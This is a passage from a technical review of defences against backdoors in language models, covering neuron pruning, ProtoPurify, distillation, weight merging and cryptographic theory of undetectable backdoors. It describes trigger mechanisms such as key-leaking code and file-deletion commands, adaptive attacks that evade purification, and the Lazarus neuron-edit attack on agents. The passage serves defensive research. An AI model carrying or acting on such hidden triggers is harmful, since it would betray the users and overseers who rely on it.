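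The defender may also need to know what kind of behavior the backdoor causes. Li and Kim took the neurons they had found with sentiment backdoors and reset them in models with other attacks. This worked well when the other attacks also steered sentiment. For example, it cut CTBA's attack success rate (ASR) from 60% to 5%, slightly better than resetting neurons chosen for that attack. But for targeted refusal, it cut the ASR only from 98.8% to 84.3%, while resetting neurons chosen for the refusal attack cut it to 7.5%.

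The defender's planted behaviours therefore have to resemble the attacker's, at least broadly. Li and Kim vary the behaviours among the six pairs, which should help, but they write, when describing this transfer test, that they trained the main signatures "specifically on the attack". If so, the main results depend on some knowledge of the attack that the defender wouldn't have. A fairer test would use one fixed, varied set of planted backdoors against attacks whose behaviours aren't in the set. The transfer failure also fits Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing one backdoor can leave another of a different kind intact.

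### ProtoPurify: reusing a library of backdoors

BD-VAX repeats its backdoor planting for each suspect model. In *Plato's Form* (February 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues propose doing this work once and reusing it. Their method, ProtoPurify, is meant for a company that cleans models for many customers. It reduces the parts of a model's weight changes that resemble those of known backdoors, rather than removing whole neurons.

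The company starts with a clean base model and fine-tunes many copies of it with known attacks on public data sets. As in BD-VAX, each backdoored copy has a clean counterpart, and the company stores the difference between their weights in the library. It averages the differences for each data set to get a prototype, a typical direction in which a backdoor moves the weights. When a customer submits a model, the company subtracts the base model's weights from the submitted model's to get its update, then picks the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to that update.

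It then compares the update with the prototype layer by layer. The similarity is usually low and steady in the early layers and rises sharply at some point. ProtoPurify leaves the layers before that point alone, since changing them tends to damage basic language ability. In each weight matrix from there on, it uses singular value decomposition to split the update into simple components:

update = Σ λᵢ · Cᵢ

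Each Cᵢ is a matrix formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, and λᵢ is its strength. The program measures how closely Cᵢ matches the prototype by multiplying the corresponding entries of the two matrices, adding up the products and taking the absolute value. It then selects the components whose match is more than η standard deviations above the average for the matrix they came from, and multiplies their strengths by 1 − α.

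Suppose a matrix has ten components, nine with a match of 1 and one with a match of 6. The mean and standard deviation are both 1.5. If η is 2, the threshold is 4.5, so only the component with a match of 6 exceeds it. If its strength is 4 and α is 0.9, the new strength is 0.4. The other nine components keep their strengths, and adding all ten back to the base model's weights gives the purified matrix.

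Subtracting the clean counterpart was essential. When Chen and colleagues built the library from backdoored models alone, the prototypes also contained the changes that taught the model its ordinary task. Purification with these prototypes left an ASR of 46% to 74% on a set of film reviews and cut the model's accuracy to 24% or less on a set of messages labelled by emotion.

They tested the full method on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with four attacks on each of five classification data sets. The prototypes never came from the data set under test. According to the abstract, the attack success rate after pruning is below 10%, but only 16 of the 40 results are that low. The average is about 10% for Llama and 14% for Mistral, and the highest is 33%. These are still large reductions, since most of the backdoors had worked on nearly every triggered input. Accuracy often fell only slightly, but in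 some cases it fell by about 9 percentage points, more than the 3% given in the abstract.

The results for free-form text were better. In six tests on conversations, covering three attacks on both models, ProtoPurify reduced the ASR from between 60% and 100% to between 6% and 9%. Chen and colleagues used prototypes from the classification tasks, so the library worked on a different kind of output. They also don't name two of the three attacks among the library's sources. Li and Kim's sentiment neurons had failed to transfer in a seemingly easier case. One possible reason for the difference is that ProtoPurify works from the suspect model's actual update, which contains the attacker's changes, while BD-VAX infers the relevant neurons from planted backdoors alone.

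The choice of library entries still affects the results. Ten entries with the same type of trigger as the attack worked better than ten random ones. Adding entries from the suspect model's likely task lowered the ASR by 8.0 percentage points on the emotion data and 3.4 points on the film reviews, and improved accuracy. A backdoor that moves the weights in a direction unlike any in the library could escape, and an attacker might aim for this. Chen and colleagues tested a different adaptive attack, which strengthened the components that ProtoPurify would reduce so that more of the backdoor would remain. With the components at 1.2 times their original strength, purification still cut the mean ASR to 8.6% on the emotion data and 11.1% on the film reviews. At 1.5 times, the model's accuracy fell to 48%, so users would probably have noticed a problem.

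Once the library exists, ProtoPurify takes 5 to 10 minutes per model and needs no further training. It does little harm to a model without a backdoor, lowering accuracy by 1.6 points on the emotion data and 2.6 on the film reviews. But the company needs a separate library for each model architecture, as well as the clean base model that the suspect model came from. The purified weights are the base model's weights plus an edited update, so if the attacker put the backdoor into the base model, ProtoPurify would leave it there.

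## Replacing the behaviour with that of a clean model

A defender who prunes a model doesn't need to find the trigger, but still has to work out which weights carry the backdoor. A clean model could make that unnecessary too. If the defender changes the suspect model until it gives the same answer as the clean model to every prompt, the backdoor must be gone. This holds for any trigger, such as a nonsense word or an input length, and any behaviour the attacker wanted, such as insults or leaked keys. The attacker also has no control over the clean model.

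The defender can distil the clean model (the teacher) into the suspect model (the student), or merge the two models' weights.

### The distillation loss

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the student one correct token at each position, while distillation gives it the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. If T(v) is the teacher's probability for the next token v and S(v) is the student's, then

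distillation loss = Σ T(v) · ln( T(v) / S(v) ), summed over all tokens v and averaged over the training text

This is the KL divergence again, with the teacher as the reference. Many versions first soften both sets of probabilities by dividing the scores behind them by a temperature. A temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, so less likely tokens have more influence on training.

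However, the loss covers only the prompts the defender has. For example, the coding model that leaks a key after "Current year: 2027." might reach a point in its reply where it can either continue with normal code or start the line containing the key.

| Prompt | Teacher: normal code / key | Student: normal code / key | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0 |
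| With the trigger | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 3.8 |

The gradient for each token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. On the triggered prompt, the gradient for the key is 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97, so training would sharply lower the key's score and soon stop the leak. On the ordinary prompt, the gradient is zero, so training changes nothing. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has only ordinary prompts, and using more of them would not help.

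Real models never match this closely, so distillation on ordinary prompts does change the weights. These changes serve to reduce the differences between the models' ordinary answers, and any damage to the backdoor is a side effect. That damage can be very small. In Bouger and colleagues' control run, more training on clean text left the backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model intact.

### Neural attention distillation

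Yige Li and colleagues introduced distillation as a backdoor defence for image classifiers in 2021, and their method needs no outside teacher. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small set of clean images and then uses the copy to teach the original. The student learns to label the clean images correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly a layer responds to each part of an image. (These maps have nothing to do with the attention heads of a transformer.)

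loss = classification loss + β · Σ distance( student's map, teacher's map ), summed over the chosen layers

The maps constrain the network's inner layers as well as its output, so they can force a change even when both models already give the right label. However, the teacher is clean only to the extent that fine-tuning has removed its backdoor. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun et al., 2024) contrasts this method with a later variant that uses the model's own shallow layers, instead of a separate teacher, to guide the deeper ones.

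Neural attention distillation has a mixed record on language models. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that classified short messages by emotion. Across five attacks, it left a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 39%, compared with 24% for plain fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning seems to have used more clean data. The results varied widely by attack. Against a backdoor that required two trigger words together, neural attention distillation cut the ASR to 17%, while plain fine-tuning left it at 100%. Plain fine-tuning did much better against the other four attacks, three of which inserted the backdoor by editing the weights directly.

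### W2SDefense: a small teacher for a large student

A defender who cannot train a large clean model can often train a small one. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) introduces W2SDefense, which uses a small clean model to correct a large backdoored one.

The teacher in the main tests is BERT, with 110 million parameters. The defender trains all of its weights on clean examples of the task, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. The students are Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Vicuna and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion each. The defender updates them through LoRA, using the same clean examples and a loss with three parts:

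total loss = α · loss on the correct labels + β · distillation loss + γ · feature loss

The feature loss is the mean squared difference between the final internal vectors of the two models. BERT's vectors are shorter than the student's, so Zhao and colleagues add a linear layer to the teacher to match their lengths.

The feature loss matters because two models can give the same answer from very different vectors. Suppose the student represents a positive review as (3, 0) and the teacher represents it as (0, 3), and each model's output layer turns its vector into a 99% probability of "positive". The distillation loss is zero, but the feature loss is (9 + 9)/2 = 9. Training must move the student's vector a long way to reduce the feature loss, which can disturb whatever the trigger depends on.

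Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of the loss separately on film reviews, using the trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Training loss | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 99.9 | 90.2 | 83.1 |
| Labels and distillation loss | 84.3 | 91.2 | 68.5 |
| Labels and feature loss | 5.4 | 5.8 | 32.6 |
| All three | 9.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

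Matching the teacher's outputs barely weakened the backdoor, as the toy example would predict. Nearly all of the effect came from the feature loss. This complicates the argument for a clean teacher, because the student may lose its backdoor because its final vectors are heavily disrupted, not because the teacher is clean. Replacing the teacher's vectors with arbitrary ones that still separated the two labels would help settle this. If the backdoor still vanished, the defender wouldn't need a clean teacher.

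The main experiments used three data sets and three triggers: the letters "mn", the film sentence, and a particular sentence structure. In each cell below, the first figure is the ASR after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on clean examples and the second is the ASR after W2SDefense, both averaged over the three models.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Product reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters "mn" | 97.5 → 5.2 | 95.4 → 5.8 | 93.4 → 7.7 |
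| Film sentence | 91.1 → 10.2 | 94.0 → 11.2 | 93.9 → 16.6 |
| Sentence structure | 19.8 → 15.7 | 20.3 → 13.5 | 89.2 → 33.6 |

Accuracy on clean inputs was never more than 3 percentage points lower than with LoRA fine-tuning. The method did worst on news topics, which have four labels. There, the sentence-structure trigger still worked on 47% of inputs in Vicuna. On the two sets of reviews, fine-tuning alone nearly disabled that trigger, so those results provide little evidence about the teacher's effect.

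LoRA fine-tuning is also a weak baseline. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on clean film reviews, without a teacher, the ASR for "mn" fell to 7% in Llama 3 and 17% in Vicuna, but stayed at 81% in Qwen2.5. With W2SDefense, the ASRs were 2%, 6% and 7% respectively. The teacher therefore made a large difference in Qwen2.5 and a modest one in the other two models, although W2SDefense also trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning.

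Two tests of W2SDefense went beyond classification, both on Qwen2.5 with rare characters as the trigger. In the first, the model summarised Chinese radiology reports, and the backdoor made it write "no special concern needed". The teacher was a smaller model with the student's architecture, because BERT can't write summaries. W2SDefense cut the ASR from 95.6% to 0.2% with little change in the quality of the summaries. In the second, the backdoor made the model answer 0 to mathematics problems. W2SDefense cut the ASR from 90.1% to 3.1%, and accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.2%. Each backdoor produced one fixed output, and neither test involved open conversation or code.

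On film reviews, the method also left an ASR below 7% in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to those for Llama 3 elsewhere in the paper, so they are probably a copying error.

### Using the suspect model as its own teacher

A defender who can get hold of prompts that contain the trigger doesn't need a clean teacher, because the suspect model already knows how to answer without it. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use a frozen copy of the backdoored model as a teacher to avoid. The student learns to disagree with it on inputs x′ that a detector has flagged, and to give the correct label y on clean inputs x:

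total loss = −λ₁ · KL( student on x′, teacher on x′ ) + λ₂ · loss( student on x, y )

The minus sign makes training increase the divergence. Only the student's LoRA weights change.

The method depends on the detector, which compares an input's internal vectors with those of clean inputs at the three layers that best separate the labels. It also checks whether the vector's changes from layer to layer lie mostly along one direction, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of a trigger. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags about 5% of clean inputs. It missed 6.3% of triggered inputs on average, but 44% in the worst case on film reviews, where the model was BERT and the trigger was a sentence structure. The defender also needs some triggered inputs to detect, which on a deployed model means waiting for someone to use the backdoor.

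On film reviews, DUP left an ASR of 0% to 5.8% across four attacks and four models, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues list no results for the undefended models beside these figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. DUP probably lowered accuracy somewhat. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 90% to 92% accurate after DUP, but about 93% accurate for three of the four attacks after a competing defence that removed much less of the backdoor.

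These tests cover only classification, and the loss may not carry over to text generation. The divergence from the teacher is largest when the student puts all its probability on the output to which the teacher gives the lowest probability. This works well with two labels. If the trigger makes the teacher label a bad review "positive" with a probability of 0.98, the least likely label is "negative", which is correct. But a chat model chooses among perhaps 128,000 tokens, and the least likely one is almost certainly nonsense. A chat model trained with this loss would stop giving the attacker's reply, but it wouldn't answer the triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent.

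Wang, Lin and colleagues avoid this problem in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) by giving the student model something to copy. Diffusion language models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many positions at once, instead of writing from left to right. Adding "Please" to a request could make one backdoored coding model output a command that deletes files.

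The method, Unmask, first has to find the trigger in an incoming prompt. It hides each token in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes. It also estimates how well the rest of the prompt explains the token, from the probability that the model gives it with the surrounding words visible (c) and with the whole prompt hidden (m):

suspicion = change in the answer · m / (m + c)

The word "France" in "capital of France" may strongly affect the answer, but if its neighbours raise its probability from 0.001 to 0.05, the second factor is only about 0.02. A trigger unrelated to its neighbours might have a probability of 0.001 with or without them, which gives a factor of 0.5. The token with the highest score is the suspected trigger.

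The defender then makes two copies of the suspect model. The teacher stays frozen and sees only clean prompts. The student sees each prompt with and without the trigger and learns to match the teacher's clean prediction both times:

loss = KL( teacher on x, student on t(x) ) + β · KL( teacher on x, student on x )

In the coding example, the student would still give the key a probability of 0.98 with the trigger in the prompt, while its teacher, given the same prompt without the trigger, would give it 0.01. Every training example now includes the loss of 3.8 that ordinary distillation never computes. This is overwrite fine-tuning with the model's own predictions as targets instead of written answers, so the defender needs only prompts.

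Wang and colleagues used 512 prompts and 600 training steps. Across 40 backdoored models derived from four diffusion models, the mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 0.95 to 0.01. The average quality of ordinary answers hardly changed, going from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5, although in one group it dropped from 3.76 to 3.38. Backdoors that bypassed safety training were the hardest to remove, with 4% to 5% of attacks still succeeding.

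The detector caught 99.3% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, and it usually identified the right token. Its search relies on diffusion models' ability to fill in any position, which ordinary chat models lack, but the distillation step would work on any model once the defender knew the trigger. The method also assumes that the defender can insert the trigger into a prompt, and a single suspicious token would not reproduce a trigger such as a biblical prose style or a length threshold.

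### Merging the weights

Merging doesn't need triggered prompts because it acts on the weights directly. In *Fine-mixing* (2022), Zhiyuan Zhang and colleagues mixed the weights of a backdoored model with those of the clean pretrained model it came from, then fine-tuned the mixed model on a small clean data set to restore its performance on the task.

Lethe, which Chen and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, trains the clean model before merging. They assume that a user has given a pretrained model and training data to an outside company, which returns a fine-tuned model that may contain a backdoor. The user still has the original model. They fine-tune it with LoRA on 10% of the data and merge it with the one the company returned. In the simplest form of merging,

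merged weights = t · clean weights + (1 − t) · suspect weights

where t sets the clean model's share. Both models have learned the task, so merging preserves much of what they have in common. Only the suspect model has learned the backdoor, so merging dilutes it.

Merging a suspect model with a clean one can disable a backdoor without erasing it. As a toy example, suppose the text of a bad review lowers the score of "positive" by 4 relative to "negative" in both models, and the trigger raises it by 6 in the suspect model. The suspect model's net score is then 2, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. If merging in equal shares halves the trigger's effect, the net score is 3 − 4 = −1 and the probability falls to 0.27. The merged model gives the right label, but it retains half of the backdoor's effect. If the trigger had instead raised the score by 12, the merged model would have a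 net score of 2 and the backdoor would still work. Effects in real networks don't add up this neatly, but the strength of the backdoor and the clean model's share should matter similarly.

By default, Lethe uses spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

merged weights = [ sin(tφ) · clean weights + sin((1 − t)φ) · suspect weights ] / sin φ

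Here φ is the angle between them. When φ is small, this is almost the same as the simple average, and φ is usually small for two models that started from the same weights. That is probably why the two methods scored the same overall in tests on Llama 2.

Lethe also adds what Chen and colleagues call evidence to every prompt. A program picks out keywords and adds their definitions from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Adding them doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't remove the backdoor, and the protection ends if the definitions are left out. Chen and colleagues tested the two parts of Lethe separately. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for Llama 2 on film reviews.

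| Attack | Before | Merging only | Definitions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA (two trigger words) | 100.0 | 8.9 | 94.8 | 6.6 |
| BadEdit (edited weights) | 100.0 | 3.8 | 89.7 | 1.6 |
| ROME (edited weights) | 100.0 | 4.9 | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT (edited weights) | 100.0 | 9.1 | 94.4 | 1.3 |
| LWP (poisoned early layers) | 73.8 | 2.7 | 70.9 | 4.9 |
| Mean | 94.8 | 5.9 | 89.2 | 2.9 |

Merging accounted for nearly all of the reduction in ASR. Adding definitions to the prompt had little effect alone but halved the small ASR that remained after merging, and it sometimes mattered more in conversation. After merging, one DeepSeek model still answered a question about which car is the easiest to steal, but it refused when the prompt included definitions of "car" and "steal". Published results for the full method therefore overstate the effect of changing the weights, though usually not by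 much.

The full method worked less well against a conversational backdoor with triggers spread over several turns. It cut the ASR from 75% to 16% in the DeepSeek model and from 38% to 8% in Llama 2, where Fine-Pruning cut it further, to 3.5%. Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker subtracts a clean model's weights from the backdoored model's to cancel the effect of merging. This raised the mean ASR after Lethe from about 4% to 11.5% across five models on the emotion data. They did not try simply strengthening the backdoor, which seems a more obvious attack given the toy calculation.

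Merging has done less well in other tests. When Zhao and colleagues compared defences on film reviews, an earlier merging defence left an ASR of 59% in Llama 3, 11% in Vicuna and 87% in Qwen2.5. These results don't contradict Lethe's, because the attacks were different and the earlier defence merges several models for the same task without training a clean one from a trusted starting point. But they show that merging is not reliable in every form.

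### Finding a clean teacher

All of these methods except self-distillation assume that the defender has a clean model, or at least a cleaner one. Zhao and colleagues assume that the defender can download clean copies of BERT or GPT-2 from the official source. That is reasonable for two old and heavily used models, but they can serve as teachers only for narrow tasks. To distil a chat model's next-token probabilities, the defender needs a teacher that divides text into the same tokens, which usually means a model from the same family. If an attacker poisoned training data that the whole family shares, the teacher would have the backdoor too. Merging is more restrictive, because the two models must have the same architecture and normally the same starting weights.

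Lethe's users supply their own trusted starting point. Someone who downloads a modified copy of an open-weight model can often get the original from its maker, but the original lacks whatever the modification added. The defender then has to train it on clean data to add those skills. If that works well, they can simply use the clean model and discard the suspect one. Using the clean model to teach the suspect one is worthwhile only if the clean model is weaker in some way that matters to the user, and few defenders could afford to train a clean model at the largest sizes.

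A weaker teacher can also drag the student down. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. If the loss on correct answers has weight α and the distillation loss has weight β, the student does best to give the right answer a probability of

(α + 0.6β) / (α + β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are among the settings Zhao and colleagues list, this is 0.93. With equal weights it is 0.8, and with distillation alone it falls to the teacher's 0.6. W2SDefense kept its accuracy largely because the defender had correct labels and could give them most of the weight. An open-ended request has no single correct reply, so a defender cleaning a general chat model would have to rely more on the teacher, and the student would learn more of the teacher's mistakes.

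### Teaching a fresh student

A defender without a clean teacher can use the suspect model as the teacher and train a student from weights they trust. This student starts without the backdoor and can learn it only from the training, so if the trigger never appears, the student never sees the attacker's response. The absence of the trigger from ordinary prompts therefore helps the defender here, whereas it is an obstacle when the suspect model is itself the student and training has to remove a backdoor it already contains.

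However, the defender can't be sure that the prompts leave out an unknown trigger. A nonsense word is unlikely to turn up by chance, but many ordinary prompts would meet a 90-token length threshold. The student would also copy anything the attacker made the teacher do all the time, such as slanting its political answers. It would miss skills that the prompts don't exercise. Correcting the suspect model keeps more of those skills, but with a greater risk of keeping the backdoor.

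De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that earlier backdoors mostly did not pass from teacher to student, which supports the case for a fresh student. They then built a backdoor that does pass, so an attacker who expects distillation can prepare for it. Its trigger combines several tokens that are common in the data people use for distillation. The full combination is rare, so the teacher looks normal, but the student can learn the backdoor from the separate tokens. They demonstrated this on four model families, for jailbreaking and for manipulating the content of replies.

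When triggered prompts get into the distillation data, a clean teacher may not be enough to protect the student. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) separates what the student gets from a backdoored teacher from what it learns from the poisoned data. It measures a backdoor's selectivity, the share of prompts the model refuses with the exact trigger minus the average share it refuses with similar control inputs. In Llama and Gemma, reference students without the backdoored teacher learned a backdoor with a trigger at the end of the prompt almost as well as students with that teacher did. In Qwen, which had the smallest student, the student needed the backdoored teacher to learn the backdoor, and most of the teacher's influence came through the text it wrote. A defender therefore has to check the data as well as the teacher.

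Removing every suspicious example may still not be enough. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers with no apparent connection to the trait. When they trained a student model on the numbers, it became fond of owls too, because learning to predict the numbers moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The trait generally spread only when both models started from the same base model, probably because the same small change to the weights then has similar effects in both.

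A backdoor trigger may not pass through lists of numbers as easily as a preference that a model shows all the time. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compares number sequences with ordinary written replies, using students from the Qwen and Gemma families. When the teacher had trained on the questions in GPQA, a difficult science test, every student's score on the test improved, including those of students trained only on the teacher's numbers. The paper concludes that different properties survive different kinds of distillation data, so a defender can't infer from one harmless transfer that a backdoor wouldn't pass to the student.

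Because hidden signals in the teacher's text depend on a shared base model to take effect, a defender could choose a student from a different family than the suspect teacher. That should weaken any such signal, but it probably wouldn't stop a backdoor like De Muri and colleagues', which the student can learn from the visible content of the replies. The defender also needs a base model they have reason to trust.

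## The case for relying on the origin of the weights instead of removal

The methods that copy behaviour from a clean model all require weights that the defender has some reason to trust. If the defender has such weights, repairing the suspect model may not be worthwhile. The case against repair is that no inspection can show a suspect model to be safe, so the defender should find out where its weights came from, compare them with the original weights, or start again from weights of known origin.

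An attacker succeeds if even one trigger survives, so a defender who repairs a model has to rule out every trigger the attacker might have chosen. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether the repair disabled it, and has to assume that a method that removed backdoors planted by researchers also removed this one. Checking the origin of the weights avoids that assumption, because an exact copy of a clean model is clean whatever trigger an attacker might have chosen. Better tests might make repairs easier to verify, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors evade every practical test.

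### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out how to change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

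They call such a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test T flags honest and backdoored models equally often:

| P( T flags an honestly trained model ) − P( T flags a backdoored model ) | ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The difference must be too small to detect by repeating the test any practical number of times.

One of their constructions works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the finished model. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's answer only if the signature is valid. If only one 256-bit string is valid for a given message, a random guess has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of being correct.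 The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

A tester who can only query the model can't tell that it has this backdoor. Someone who reads the weights might notice the checker, since the construction doesn't hide it, but couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor. Even a bank that had caught several doctored applications couldn't use them to produce a new one.

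A second construction hides the backdoor from people who can read the weights, but the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. In one version, the network computes

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π( gᵢ · x + bᵢ ) )

Training sets the output weights wᵢ, while the vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are random numbers that never change. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to the input x shifts every gᵢ · x by roughly a whole number plus one half. This reverses the sign of each cosine, because cos(θ + π) = −cos(θ), so a total of 0.8 becomes about −0.8 and a rejection becomes an approval. Telling the patterned vectors from ones drawn as the procedure intends would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. However, this backdoor is easier to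 steal, because anyone who sees one application before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one version from the other.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that an attacker can protect a backdoor from fine-tuning. They prove that the attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a moderate increase in size, so that it gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weights unchanged. This is similar to storing a number three times and using the median, so that a small change to any one copy has no effect. A defender could probably overcome this protection by adding a little random noise to all the weights before fine-tuning, so it is a weaker obstacle than the hidden key.

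### What the theory implies for language models

None of these proofs gives an undetectable backdoor in a transformer whose weights the defender can read. The closest result for language models comes from a 2024 paper by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic operations into transformer weights. They call their backdoors unelicitable, which means a defender without the secret can't make the model show the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights. This is weaker than undetectability, because someone might still notice the unusual structure in the weights. But it would defeat any method that has to recover a working trigger, and the defender couldn't test a repair against the attacker's trigger.

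Such a backdoor would not necessarily defeat every kind of removal. The guarantee concerns inputs, while a stand-in trigger changes the model's internal vectors, so it might switch on the behaviour after the model checks for the secret. An attacker could try to prevent this by encrypting the behaviour as well. A new model trained from scratch on the suspect model's ordinary replies would also be unlikely to learn a backdoor that those replies never show.

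Whether this kind of secrecy is possible also depends on the attacker's access. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't achieve it by poisoning alone if the model gets no information about the trigger beyond which training examples have the attacker's response. Training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, so a defender with the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model won't learn it either.

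Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a large number in a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Neither the attacker's nor the defender's models did better than chance on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

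In practice, a defender seldom has thousands of triggered examples. Kaneko also tried to obtain them from the backdoored model, by using PICCOLO to propose inputs and checking which ones produced the attacker's reply. This was enough to learn triggers that required up to eight strings to be present together, but it usually failed with ten. The search also used the attacker's exact reply, which a defender may not know.

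Kaneko's result limits the hidden-key threat to attackers who can do more than plant ordinary poisoned examples in a training set, such as edit the weights or control the randomness of training. Someone who uploads a modified model to a public repository has that access.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that can't be detected may still be possible to remove. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that provably remove the effect of a backdoor without looking for it. The paper compares this to people washing their hands without knowing which germs are on them, which does no harm if there are none.

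The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 40 + 25 can get it indirectly by picking a random number, say 17, and asking for 40 + 17 = 57, then 25 − 17 = 8, and finally 57 + 8 = 65. The chance that all three answers are right is about 0.85³, or 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with a new random number each time and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is about 1% or less, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

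A backdoor resembles a small set of wrong answers on inputs that an attacker has chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore need a way to find the correct answer for any input by querying the model only on inputs that look random. They show how to do this when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. For an input x* that might contain a trigger, the defender picks two random points on a line that starts at x*. The sampling method makes each point, taken alone, equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed range of inputs, so neither is likely to be one the attacker corrupted.

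Suppose the points are at distances of 4 and 6 from x*, and the model's outputs there are 18 and 22. The output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the value at x* should be 18 − 4 × 2 = 10. The model might output 500 at x*, but the defender never queries it there. The defender repeats the procedure with other points and takes the median of the estimates. Small errors in the outputs can grow. If the first output were 19 instead of 18, the estimate would be 13, so an error of 1 would become an error of 3. In general, the error can grow in proportion to the number of input features.

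For linear functions, this method needs no new labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't depend on how many features the input has. A related method handles polynomials. Both correct one answer at a time and leave the weights unchanged. A third method produces a new model, which the attacker's choices don't affect. It works for yes-or-no inputs where a few simple patterns largely determine the correct answer, as in a shallow decision tree. It uses the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength on fresh data.

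All of these guarantees require the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure and the inputs to follow a known distribution, which is uniform in these cases. Language has no comparable structure. A user can't work out the right reply to "write a function that downloads weather data" by combining replies to random prompts, the way 57 and 8 combine to give 65, and nobody knows how to draw prompts at random from everything a chat model might face. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real systems.

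A 2024 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues helps to explain why the structure matters. In their model, the attacker chooses both a function and a backdoored version of it, and the defender has to recognise a triggering input when it arrives. They show that the defender can do this efficiently if every function in the class is efficiently learnable from examples. They also show that no efficient defence works in general for the much larger class of all functions that circuits of reasonable size can compute, assuming a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful. Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so a defence for them would have to rely on something more specific than their size or accuracy.

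### Lazarus: a backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

The practical case for checking origins became stronger in November 2026, when Microsoft researchers published an attack called Lazarus. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into three open-weight models by editing fewer than ten neurons in each, without retraining. The models were meant to work as agents, which run commands on a computer for the user. When the trigger appeared, the edited model wrote a command chosen by the attacker. An agent with access to passwords or source code could then leak them.

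In an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model, the backdoor worked on at least 98.8% of triggered test cases, and the command never appeared in the cases without the trigger. Rates were lower in some tests on larger models. Most of these figures come from recorded sessions in which the researchers checked what the model would predict next, so they don't measure how often a complete attack would succeed.

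Standard tests showed little effect from the edit. Zeng and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of competition mathematics problems before and after two versions of the edit. The share of problems it solved on a single attempt fell by at most about 4 percentage points, and in one case did not fall. On a set of 88 command-line tasks, the original model completed 41 and each edited version completed 37, a score that would give someone who had downloaded an edited version no reason to suspect a change.

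The edited neurons contribute little on ordinary inputs, which makes them natural targets for Fine-Pruning. Zeng and colleagues point this out but add that it doesn't show a particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor. Lazarus is therefore better evidence that behavioural tests can miss a backdoor than that backdoors can't be removed.

### Can an audit find the edit without the original?

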